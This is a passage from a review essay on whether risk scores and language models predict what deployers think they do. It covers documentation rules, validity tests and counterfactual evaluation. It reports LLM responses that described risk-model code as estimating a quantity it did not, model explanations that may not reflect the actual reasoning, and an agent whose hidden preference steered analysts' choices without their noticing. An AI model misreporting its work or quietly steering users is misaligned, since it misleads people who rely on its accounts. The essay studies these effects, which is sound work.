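| The assistant was wrong, and the doctor kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, doctors gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They had some reason to trust the sources, since the assistant was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three doctors rating a question saw support for its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Judging by the study's counts, the assistant alone was right in about 87% of cases, so the doctors would have scored higher on average if they had copied it every time.

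A supporting source is thus a useful but imperfect sign that an answer is right, and these doctors seem to have been easily misled when the sign was wrong. The evidence that they were easily misled is thin, as it comes from only 48 disagreements. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad sources at random. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have judged the sources more generously, in which case the sources caused fewer of the reversals than the table suggests.

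Something similar seems to happen with real patients. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a language-model assistant in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics, where the model's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases. It still made a harmful recommendation in 7.8% of visits, and clinicians followed the harmful advice at least partly in 59% of those, or about 46 per 1,000 visits overall. A follow-up review found that no patient was harmed as a result.

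### Reasons that may not be the reasons

Assistants also explain their answers, and a good explanation looks like evidence of good reasoning. For *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. When the researchers deleted each concept from the question and asked again, only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer.

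Deletions changed 21% of correct answers and 40% of incorrect ones, so the models seemed to do worse on this test when they answered correctly. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach a correct answer by a shortcut and then make up a plausible explanation.

Exam questions often contain several clues to the same disease, which could explain at least part of this result. If a patient has a rash, a fever and a revealing travel history, deleting any one of them may leave enough to reach the same diagnosis, even if the model used all three. Questions with more clues would also be easier, so correct answers would change less often. The test therefore can't show that a model didn't use the findings it named, but it does show that a doctor shouldn't read the explanation as a list of what would change the model's answer, which is the mistake people make with feature importance.

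### Language models that build risk models

An analyst can now describe a dataset to a language model and ask for a finished risk model. The language model then makes choices a human developer used to make, including what to predict and which records to train on. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models detect decision dependency when making these choices.

In the child-welfare version of their test, hotline workers decide whether to investigate a report, and the data record whether someone reported the child again within six months. Workers need to know the risk if nobody investigates, E[*Y*(0) | *X*]. The simplest solution is to train only on reports that nobody investigated. Zhang and Coston also accepted code that used the decision as an input and set it to "no investigation" when making predictions, or that gave extra weight to the kinds of uninvestigated reports that are rare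 in the data.

They tested 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, six in August 2026 and five newer ones in September. They sent each model 30 separate requests for every version of the prompt and dataset, which produced 9,240 responses. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method.

| Models and prompt | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six earlier models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
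| Six earlier models, plain description | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models, plain description | 100% | 99% | 99% |

A plain description was enough for the newer models. It explained how the intervention could affect outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but it contained no formulas and didn't spell out the target.

The 23% is an average across models that performed very differently. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of its 30 child-welfare responses and Claude Fable 5.1 in seven, while the other three newer models did so in only three of their combined 90. The high rate for employment may partly reflect memory. That dataset is famous in research on cause and effect, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models had seen that research during training.

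The mistake may matter least in healthcare, even though its 2% looks like the worst result. The data come from the synthetic version of the care-management study, in which only about 0.9% of records belong to patients in the programme, so the programme can hardly have affected the recorded costs. A bigger problem is that the label is cost, so code that counted as suitable in this test would still rank patients by spending and could reproduce the best-known mistake in the field.

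Predicting the recorded outcome may not have been a mistake. The prompts without guidance described the setting and the data but never stated the target, and some users want a forecast under current practice. People who build models overlook the problem too, as Prosepe and colleagues found in their review of Covid-19 models.

The newer models often described the problem but left it in the code. Without guidance, 57% of their child-welfare responses explained that past decisions affect the recorded outcomes but still used an unsuitable method. Most of these (63 of 86) warned that the code didn't estimate what the risk would be without an investigation. An analyst who ran the code without reading the warning would not know to ask for a different model.

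False assurances were rarer. These were responses that claimed to estimate the right quantity when the code didn't, or that misdescribed the code. Across the three settings, they made up 1.1% of the newer models' responses without guidance. Among the earlier models, they were most common when the prompt described the setting, at 8.1%. One response from an earlier model included code that trained a predictor on investigated and uninvestigated cases together, but described the predictor as ranking children by their risk if nobody investigated.

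Even suitable code depends on the assumption that past decision-makers relied only on what is in the records. When the prompt told the models to train on untreated cases, 21% of the newer models' responses named at least one assumption behind the method, compared with 2.4% of the earlier models' responses. An analyst who gets working code without a list of assumptions may not realise there is anything left to check.

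Zhang and Coston scored the code without running it and had no comparison group of human analysts. They used another language model for the scoring, but on the main question its scores for the newer models matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 checks.

### When the agent favours one measure

We might expect a human analyst to catch a poor choice of target. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how much analysts defer to an AI agent on such choices. They asked 50 people with experience in estimating cause and effect to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysts worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work.

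The task included four decisions with two defensible options each. For example, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, analysts could measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to costs. This is a choice of label, and the two measures could favour different farms. The analysts didn't know that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

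The analysts chose the agent's preferred option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% if the agent had had no influence. The agent's preference also made analysts 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Its direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But the four earlier choices also influenced that recommendation. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the agent's preferences alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common one.

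Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. If an agency had asked these analysts why they chose a measure, they would have given sensible answers that didn't reveal that a coin toss had decided the choice.

The researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 people had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to fit the results, but this is unlikely to explain an effect this large. A more important limit is that both options were always reasonable, so following the agent was never a mistake. The study therefore can't show whether analysts would also accept an agent's choice to ignore decision dependency, which an expert might recognize as an error. Herdağdelen and colleagues still show that a person's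 approval is weak evidence that the person chose the target.

### Where the comparison with risk scores fails

A risk score has one training objective, so a deployer can correct a misreading with a sentence such as "this predicts an emergency admission within a year". No equivalent sentence exists for a language model, because several objectives shaped each reply and the reply's meaning also depends on the question.

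That flexibility sometimes lets users correct the target themselves, if they know enough to describe it. When Zhang and Coston told the newer language models what the predictions were for, the models wrote different code. But telling Allegheny's call workers what their score predicted couldn't change the score, and a better target required a new model.

Checking calibration is harder, because a reply that calls migraine "the most likely explanation" gives a hospital no number to compare with what happened. Any percentage in the reply is also generated text, and nobody should treat it as a probability until someone has checked many such percentages against real outcomes.

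In other ways, a language model's errors are easier to find. A doctor can open a citation and an analyst can read the code, but a nurse can't tell what is wrong with a score of 0.60 by looking at it. Checking doesn't always help, though, since the dermatologists had looked at the sources and still gave up their correct answers.

Language models can also generate arguments for their recommendations. The caseworkers in Douglas County mostly ignored a score that conflicted with their judgment, and the score came with no way to answer their objections. The analysts in the farming study had an assistant that could give reasonable arguments for its choice, and they usually accepted that choice. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but a deployer who has seen staff ignore a risk score shouldn't expect them to reject a language model's recommendations as easily.

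The evidence that the training objective causes the errors is weaker for language models. Obermeyer and colleagues could retrain a model on the same patients with a different label and measure what changed. Outside researchers can't do that with the leading commercial language models, so when one of these models accepts a false premise, they can't easily tell whether the cause was pretraining, the raters or the tests. Abdullah and colleagues could change the reward because they used a small model with openly available weights, but they also changed the training questions and the number of training rounds at the same time.

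## Does documentation tell deployers what a model was trained to predict?

A hospital that buys a risk score rarely sees the data used to train it. Staff learn what the score predicts from the developer's documentation, such as a technical manual, a page in the records software or a sales brochure. This documentation can prevent a misreading only if it states the target, someone at the hospital reads it, and the hospital then changes how it uses the score. Researchers have mostly studied whether documents contain the right information, and know much less about whether hospitals read and act on them.

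### Five facts about a target

To interpret a score, a deployer needs to know the exact label and its source, the time window, the treatment people in the training data were getting, the decision the developer built the score for, and the uses it doesn't support.

The whole description of an invented product called ReturnRisk might read, "ReturnRisk identifies patients at high risk of readmission, so that care teams can step in early. AUROC: 0.78." A reader can't tell whether a patient who goes to a different hospital counts as readmitted, or how soon "early" is.

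| What the deployer needs to know | Entry for ReturnRisk |
|---|---|
| Label | 1 if this hospital's billing system shows an unplanned overnight admission, otherwise 0. Patients who went to another hospital or died at home count as 0. |
| Time window | The 30 days after discharge. The score uses information on file at 8 a.m. on the day of discharge. |
| Past treatment | A nurse telephoned about 20% of the patients in the training data after they went home, mostly those whom ward staff considered frail. |
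| Intended decision | Choosing which patients a nurse should telephone within two days of discharge. |
| Unsupported uses | Deciding whether someone is well enough to go home, withdrawing services from patients with low scores, or estimating who would benefit most from a call. |

Suppose that of every 1,000 patients who go home, 150 return to this hospital, 40 go to a different one and 20 die at home. The last two groups, 60 of the 210 patients with bad outcomes (29%), have the same label as patients who fully recover. Someone who had read only the vague description might assume that the label captures all 210 bad outcomes.

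The entry on past treatment warns of decision dependency. Frail patients may have low scores partly because a nurse usually called them, so if a hospital stopped calling frail patients with low scores, more of them could return to the hospital.

Developers can easily document most of this, because they must decide what counts as a positive label, and over what period, to build the training table. Past treatment is harder to describe because the hospital may not have recorded it, but an entry of "not known" would still be useful.

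### What the standard formats include

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that could accompany any machine-learning model. Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University followed in 2020 with the Model Facts label, a one-page summary for clinicians that resembles a medicine label. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for research papers on prediction models in health care. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies, has its own model card for health products.

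The table shows which formats have a specific entry for each of the five facts.

| Format | Label | Time window | Past treatment | Intended decision | Unsupported uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card (2019) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model Facts label | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| TRIPOD+AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coalition for Health AI card | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

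A developer can describe the label a model was trained to predict on an ordinary model card, for example under training data, but it isn't obvious when this description is missing.

TRIPOD+AI requires the most detail about the target. Researchers must define the outcome, explain why they chose it, and report whether they assessed it consistently across social groups. They must also describe any relevant treatments and how the analysis handled them. A developer who met these requirements for a model that predicts medical spending would have had to explain why spending was a fair measure of need for both Black and White patients. But TRIPOD+AI applies to research papers, and a hospital can buy a product that no paper describes.

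### How complete are the documents?

*Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models* (Lu et al., 2022) compared Epic's documents for 12 of its models with a range of published guidelines. For the median guideline, the documents supplied 53% of the items. The share was 52% for the 2019 model card, highest for the Model Facts label (74%), and lowest for the ML Test Score (18%), an engineering checklist for models in live use.

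The document for Epic's sepsis model supplied 71% of the Model Facts items and 47% of the model card items. These percentages count every item equally, so omitting the label lowers the score as much as omitting a contact address. A hospital therefore can't tell from the 71% whether the document disclosed that Epic dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The study predates the American disclosure rule described below, and Epic's documents may have changed since.

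Research papers haven't been much better. *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* checked 152 studies against the 2015 TRIPOD checklist. The median study reported 38.7% of the items and the best reported 65%. Nearly all (144) discussed the study's limitations, but only 61 reported the model's potential clinical use and the implications for future research. A hospital would therefore have struggled to find out from most of these papers what decision the model was for.

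Publishing a checklist doesn't guarantee authors will follow it. *The reporting of prognostic prediction models for obstetric care was poor* found a median adherence of 43.9% in papers from 2011 to 2015 and 46.7% in those from 2016 to 2020, after TRIPOD came out. Papers with a statistician or epidemiologist on the team did no better. Reporting showed some signs of improvement from 2018 onwards. Both reviews are too old to show whether TRIPOD+AI has helped.

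### The American rule for health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health records software in the United States, and 96% of hospitals had a certified product in 2021. Since January 2025, an ONC rule called HTI-1 has required certified vendors to disclose 31 facts, known as source attributes, about each predictive tool they supply. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls the rule the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records.

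The rule covers any technology that supports decisions by learning relationships from training data and producing an output such as a prediction or recommendation, according to the definition in Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). ONC's *Decision Support Interventions* says vendors must also describe other companies' tools that they supply as part of a certified product.

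HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the output, intended use, out-of-scope use and training data among the details that users should be able to read in plain language. But none of the rule's 31 attributes is specifically for the training label or past treatment. A vendor can describe a model's output as "risk of sepsis, from 0 to 100" without mentioning that the label came from billing codes.

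ONC has now decided to end the requirement, as it proposed in HTI-5. The proposal appeared in the Federal Register (2025) that December and would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final version, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*.

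From 28 December 2026, the certification programme will no longer require vendors to display source attributes, keep them up to date or manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, confirms the date. Until then, HTI-1's disclosure requirement remains in force.

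### Did anyone read the disclosures?

ONC's main argument was that nobody seemed to use the attributes. In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell vendors and hospital leaders to "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC wrote in its proposal that it had no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator looking at the attributes. It also had no public evidence that the disclosures had led any hospital to drop a poor algorithm or test one on local data.

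When ONC introduced HTI-1, it estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, saving up to $3 billion over ten years. Those savings had not appeared by the time of the proposal, and ONC had found no research suggesting that the disclosures had improved how hospitals evaluate or use AI.

This is a serious case for lighter rules. Maintaining a disclosure that changes no decisions wastes money, and readers can miss the few facts they need in a list of 31 attributes. Certified vendors also complained about having to meet requirements that did not apply to other companies selling similar AI. Some of the burden had little to do with transparency. For example, certified software had to support predictive tools that used any item in a standard dataset, including the type of a patient's phone number.

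The EHR Association (2026), which represents records vendors, was pleased with several changes in the final rule. The government expects the rule to save $108.1 million a year, but that figure covers all of the rule's changes, so it doesn't show what the AI disclosures cost.

The evidence that nobody read the attributes is weak. They had been available for less than a year when ONC published its proposal, and the claim that clinicians lack the time or training to use them came from the vendors who had to produce them. ONC may have found no public evidence that hospitals were reading them only because nobody had studied the question.

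Bedside clinicians may also have been the wrong people to study. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a large majority of public comments on this part of the rule opposed it, and that some pointed out that the real readers are the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. A committee that reads a document once, before signing a contract, can affect every patient the model later scores, and a count of how often nurses open the page would not include that reading.

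Some evidence suggests that hospitals lack this information. In a letter opposing the change, the California Department of Justice (2026) described an inquiry into hospitals' algorithms that it began in 2022. Many hospitals said that they relied on vendors' own assessments that their tools were ethical and unbiased, and that vendors kept important details secret. The letter also cites a 2025 survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. It reports that the coalition had introduced its card in 36 health systems.

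These figures show that people want documents and that some hospitals have them. Neither shows that a hospital rejected or changed a product because of what it read, and people who join a coalition that promotes responsible AI will probably call transparency important. California argues that if hospitals find model cards hard to use, ONC should improve the cards. A shorter list that included the label would have answered part of ONC's objection and given hospitals a fact that the longer list left out.

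Hospitals can still get the information by making it a condition of purchase, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. Large health systems can probably insist on this, but a small rural hospital may have little bargaining power with its records vendor. Nonalgorithmic also points to a Medicare pilot in which AI companies review requests for care and are paid partly from the savings on denials. Anyone who reads those systems' output as a neutral judgement of medical need would want to know how the vendor is paid. The developer's funding source was one of the 31 attributes.

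### What other laws require

ONC argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Neither fully replaces the disclosures.

The FDA regulates medical devices, but Congress has exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. One condition is that clinicians can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, advises developers to explain the software's purpose, its inputs, how the algorithm works and the data behind it. A good explanation of the data would include the label the model was trained to predict. But the guidance is not binding, and a developer could list every input and still leave clinicians unsure what the model predicts.

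The discrimination rule requires health-care providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs. Race was not an input to the algorithm that predicted medical spending, so a hospital that searched only for such inputs could have missed the best-known case of racial bias in the field. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied.

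California's attorney general has warned that a healthcare provider may break state law if it uses predictions based on past insurance claims to decide who gets care and this disadvantages groups with poor access to care. A hospital could therefore be liable for misusing a score even if the vendor never disclosed what the model was trained to predict.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give deployers clear instructions. These must cover the system's intended purpose, accuracy and known risks, and any information deployers need to interpret its output. High-risk uses include deciding who gets public benefits and sorting emergency patients by urgency. Article 13 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that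 already need safety checks, such as many medical devices.

Article 13 should help, because a provider would find it hard to explain how to interpret a score without stating the target. But it doesn't specifically list the training objective. The Act's separate requirements for technical documentation do, and providers must state there what the system is "designed to optimise for". The pathologists who tried an AI assistant for prostate cancer had asked for the same information in almost the same words. Regulators can demand this documentation, but deployers have no general right to see it.

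### Would disclosure have prevented the known failures?

No study appears to have compared patient outcomes at hospitals with good and bad documentation, but the failures already described give some idea of what disclosure might achieve.

In the spending case, the target was fairly public, since the Society of Actuaries had openly judged such tools by how well they predicted cost. Buyers may not have known what the software predicted, or they may have known and assumed that cost was close enough to need. If they knew, better documentation would have helped only if it also explained how cost could understate need. Access to the training objective did, however, allow Obermeyer and colleagues to trace the bias to the label and test a replacement.

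If the documentation for the first version of Epic's sepsis model had clearly described the label, hospitals could have learned that alerts might arrive after doctors had already acted, but not how often. Kamran and colleagues had to test the model on patients' records to find that it did no better than guessing before any doctor had acted. Such documentation could have helped hospitals most by specifying which test to run before switching the alerts on.

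Some uses would be harmful even if the documentation described the label perfectly. According to California's letter, an algorithm at the University of California, San Francisco, predicted which patients would miss appointments so that clinics could book a second patient into the same slot. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. The algorithm predicted what the clinics wanted it to predict, so an accurate entry for the label would not have revealed the problem. An entry on unsupported uses might have, but only if the developer had thought about who tends to miss appointments and why.

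Documentation can also be wrong. In 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with a health-care AI company accused of making false claims to providers about its products. Hospitals and regulators can at least check and enforce a written claim, but a hospital that trusts a false document may be worse off than one that knows it has no information.

The clearest example of documentation improving a model is the introduction to the prostate cancer assistant. Writing it led the team to add labels and retrain the model before any pathologist had read the finished version. Requiring developers to justify their choice of label could therefore do some good even if ONC is right that few clinicians would read the justification. But the assistant's team was working closely with its future users, and a vendor filling in a compulsory form might just enter the product's name as the prediction target.

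## Which evaluations expose a wrong target before deployment?

Since testing on held-back records can't expose a wrong target, a hospital or public agency needs other tests. The table lists six in a suggested order. The early ones mostly use existing records, so it makes sense to run them before paying for the later ones.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the intended outcome with the label | A label that plainly differs from the outcome | How much the difference matters |
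| Check the score against other measures of the outcome | A score that means different things for different groups | Errors that all the measures share |
| Check whether the score predicts something it shouldn't | A score that mostly tracks age, race or address | A poor label that is still easier to predict than those |
| Estimate outcomes without the intervention | Risk that past interventions have hidden | The influence of anything missing from the records |
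| Run the model silently on live cases | Faults that appear only in current local data | A wrong target, if the label stays the same |
| Run a trial | Whether using the model helps people | Why it helps or fails to help |

### Writing down the intended outcome

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) sets out four steps for organisations that use algorithms. The organisation lists all its algorithms, screens each one for bias, retrains or abandons the biased ones, and appoints a senior person and a diverse team to keep checking. Screening begins by comparing the "ideal target" (the intended outcome) with the "actual target" (the label).

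Finding out what a model actually predicts can take some work. In the playbook's imagined example, an analyst asks the head of a health team what its "risk engine" predicts, and the head answers "risk". The analyst has to read the developer's promotional material to learn that the model predicts next year's medical costs. The analyst then asks what decision the score informs, and learns that the team uses it to find patients whose health is likely to get worse. The intended outcome is therefore a need for care that extra help could meet.

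The playbook records each comparison in four columns. Here is an entry for FallAlert, a fictional score that a county plans to use to choose which residents over 75 a nurse will visit at home to prevent falls.

| Algorithm | Intended outcome | Label | Risk of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| FallAlert | An injury from a fall in the next year | A fall recorded at the county hospital in the next year | High. The hospital is in the town, and people in the countryside often go elsewhere or see a family doctor |

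Comparing an algorithm's intended target with its actual one takes an afternoon and no data, but it can show only that bias is possible. Obermeyer and colleagues give six real examples in their table and rate the risk of bias as high in all six. An organisation with dozens of algorithms will therefore need measurements to decide which mismatches matter.

### Checking the score against other measures

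In psychology, a measure has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same thing. Obermeyer and colleagues test for this by sorting people into bands by score and plotting each band's average on another measure of the intended outcome, with a separate line for each group. If the score means the same thing for every group, the lines coincide.

Suppose the county has 10,000 residents over 75, half in the town and half in the countryside. FallAlert places 2,000 of them in its high band, 1,600 from the town and 400 from the countryside.

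| Residents in the high band | Town | Countryside |
|---|---|---|
| Fall recorded at the county hospital (the label) | 30% | 30% |
| Broken bone recorded at any hospital in the region | 5% | 9% |
| Injury from a fall, reported in a telephone survey | 35% | 55% |
| Slower than the median on a walking test | 64% | 74% |

The first row would have reassured the county, but the other three suggest that rural residents are in more danger than town residents with the same score.

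Each of these measures is flawed in a different way. Many injuries don't involve a broken bone, people forget falls, and the walking test measures unsteadiness rather than injury. It would therefore be a coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. In their paper on validity, Coston and colleagues relay a warning that a comparison measure may share the limitations of the measure under test. Ambulance arrivals at the county's own hospital, for example, would probably have agreed with the label, because both omit people who go elsewhere.

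Evaluators should choose what to measure based on the decision the system informs. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with an emergency department whose triage scale depends partly on how many resources a patient will probably use. Doctors and nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory results and outcomes in the hospital's records. The team focused on missed cases because an unnecessary quick assessment does little harm. The scale caught the listed conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients.

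Sometimes an organisation has to collect the missing measurements itself. Another of the playbook's partners wanted to find people with badly controlled diabetes, but many people had never had the necessary blood test. The partner trained a model on those who had been tested, and planned to post home testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores. The results would show whether the model works for people like them.

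### Can imperfect measures refute a target?

These tests can prove a target wrong, as Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) explain in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, even though nobody can measure the intended outcome perfectly. They can't prove a target correct, because they only compare one stand-in for that outcome with another.

Suppose that 40% of high-band residents in both places had an injury, and that the telephone survey detects 80% of real injuries and wrongly counts 10% of uninjured residents as injured. The survey will report 38% in both places (0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%). If it reports 35% in one place and 55% in the other, the true rates must differ, apart from sampling error. The county only needs to know that the survey is equally accurate in both places, not how accurate it is.

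One unbiased measure can refute the claim that a score means the same for both groups, but a match can't confirm it without further assumptions. For example, a survey that counted half of all residents as injured, whatever had happened to them, would report 50% in both places even if the true rates were far apart.

This reasoning applies to consequences of the outcome, such as broken bones and survey answers, but reverses for its causes, such as the unsteadiness that the walking test detects. If unsteadiness leads to injury in the same way in both places, equal unsteadiness at every score implies equal danger, but a difference in unsteadiness is weaker evidence that the danger differs.

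At least one measure has to be unbiased, and Mhasawade and colleagues have no general way to identify it from the data alone. If people in the countryside are more willing to tell a stranger about a fall, the survey gap is not evidence of a real difference in falls. This is a good reason to use several measures whose errors have different causes.

They also show that correcting a model using a biased label can reduce one disparity while widening another. In the synthetic version of the health-cost algorithm's data, a model predicted spending without using race, and Black and White patients with the same score had different levels of spending. Adding race as an input removed most of that gap, so the model looked fairer, but the gap in chronic conditions between Black and White patients with the same score widened.

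### Does the score predict something it shouldn't?

A measure has *discriminant validity* if it doesn't capture things it isn't supposed to measure. FallAlert should predict injuries better than it predicts who lives near the hospital. Some correlation between the score and address is acceptable, since address may be related to real danger, but it is hard to decide how much correlation is too much.

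In January 2026, the statistician Amanda Coston proposed a test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that avoids choosing a threshold. It compares how well a score predicts an "impermissible" outcome, such as race, with how well it predicts one or more permitted outcomes:

1. On a set-aside sample, the analyst fits a separate curve for each outcome that converts the score into a probability of that outcome.
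2. On the remaining cases, the analyst calculates each person's prediction error for each outcome.
3. With one permitted outcome, the analyst subtracts its error from the error on the impermissible outcome for each person. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by size, then checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones.
4. With several permitted outcomes, the analyst ranks the errors within each person. The average rank of the impermissible outcome is then compared with the ranks that appear when a computer shuffles the errors at random.

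The score passes only with strong evidence that the impermissible outcome is harder to predict. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Here are the results for FallAlert, using the walking test as the permitted outcome.

| Score band | Residents | Slower than the median | Live in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,000 | 40% | 30% |
| Middle | 4,000 | 52% | 55% |
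| High | 2,000 | 66% | 80% |
| Average squared error | | 0.241 | 0.215 |

FallAlert's score rises with unsteadiness, so it has some value. But a score with no information would have an error of 0.25 in both columns, and FallAlert improves on that much more for address than for unsteadiness, so it can't pass. The county should ask the developer for a model trained on injuries treated anywhere in the region.

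Coston's main application is a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but failed it for race. It predicted race better than the first-year grades it was supposed to predict, with an AUROC of 0.89 for race and 0.63 for grades.

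The test has a weakness that could affect this result, because about 93% of the students in the data were White. After step 1, even a useless score would give every student a 93% chance of being White, and that prediction would have a very small error for the White students. Race would therefore look like the best-predicted outcome for most students, whatever the model had learned. In the actual test, it was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of students.

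Another result in the paper suggests that this problem is real. The model could hardly identify the roughly 8% of students who came from high-income families (AUROC 0.54), but it still failed the test for family income. The AUROC of 0.89 is therefore better evidence of a problem with race than the failed test is. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing permitted and impermissible outcomes that are about equally common, as in the FallAlert table, or by comparing each error with that of a score that carries no information.

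Coston also tested COMPAS, with rearrest as the permitted outcome. COMPAS failed the test on two attributes, being under 25 and, very narrowly, being Black. Its scores predicted rearrest with an AUROC of 0.70 and being under 25 with an AUROC of 0.69. Even a pass would have shown little, because rearrest is itself a doubtful measure of crime.

### Estimating outcomes without the intervention

The tests so far don't account for how earlier decisions affect the outcomes being measured. If nurses already visit many frail residents, those residents may look safe on every measure of injury, so the county needs to estimate what would have happened without the visits.

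Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, using more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline. The outcome was whether someone reported the child again within six months. They did not use removal from home because that label exists only for calls the county investigated.

One model was trained on all the calls and another only on calls that the county had not investigated. Testing only on uninvestigated calls would be misleading, because the families in those calls differ from the rest. One remedy is *reweighting*. If the county investigated 80% of calls of one kind, each of the remaining 20% counts five times, so together they represent the whole group.

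Coston and colleagues used a *doubly robust* estimate, which combines reweighting with a prediction. Let *s* be the predicted risk without an investigation and π the chance that the county would investigate such a call. An investigated call contributes *s*. An uninvestigated call with outcome *Y* contributes

*s* + (*Y* − *s*) / (1 − π).

With a predicted risk *s* = 0.3 and an estimated chance of investigation π = 0.8, the contribution is 3.8 if someone reports the child again and −1.2 if nobody does. Neither number is meaningful for one child, but the contributions average 0.3 if 30% of such children are reported again. The average over many calls is approximately right if either the predicted risks or the estimated chances of investigation are right.

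The choice of test changed which model looked better.

| How the researchers tested the models | Better model |
|---|---|
| Against all recorded outcomes | The one trained on all calls |
| On uninvestigated calls only | Neither |
| With the doubly robust estimate | The one trained on uninvestigated calls |

They had two further reasons to trust the last row. In simulated data, where they knew what would have happened to each case either way, the doubly robust estimate came closest to the truth and the ordinary test ranked the wrong model higher. In the real data, they checked whether each model's scores also predicted removal from home after an investigation. The AUROC was 0.48 for the model trained on all calls, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.62 for the other. If the county had investigated the highest-scoring half of calls, it would have missed nearly half of the removed children using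 the first model and 27% using the second.

An AUROC of 0.62 is modest. The agency itself decides whether to remove a child, so the comparison partly measures agreement with caseworkers. But if a child-safety score can't identify the cases caseworkers consider most serious, that needs an explanation.

Ignoring past interventions can also make a sound model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where only boys can attend tutoring and everyone who attends passes the exam. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail *without* tutoring will appear to raise more false alarms for boys than for girls, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed.

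All these methods depend on two main assumptions. The first, *no unmeasured confounding*, is that past decision-makers relied only on information in the records. Nobody can test this with the records alone, but Coston and colleagues think it may be reasonable here because the data captured most of what the call screeners used.

The second assumption is *overlap*, which means that every kind of case had some chance of going without the intervention. Analysts can check this against past decisions. If the county investigated 99% of some kind of call, each call it didn't investigate counts 100 times, and a few unusual families can determine the result. Analysts can leave such cases out, but then the results don't apply to them.

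Sometimes the data support neither assumption, as in the clinical example in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026), which covers treatment that continues over time. The main tests of the model therefore had to assume that the estimated treatment effects were correct. A hospital in this position should say that it doesn't know the risk without treatment, and should not use the score to withhold treatment.

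### Running the model silently

In a *silent evaluation*, the model scores live cases, but the people making decisions can't see the scores. Staff treat patients as usual, and researchers later compare the scores with what happened. Because nobody acts on the scores, they can't become self-fulfilling.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model for babies with swollen kidneys. The swelling often goes away by itself, but some babies have a blockage that needs surgery. The model uses ultrasound images to predict which babies will have an operation. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-back images. When the team ran it silently at a children's hospital in Toronto from August to December 2020, the AUROC fell to 0.50 and the model flagged every kidney.

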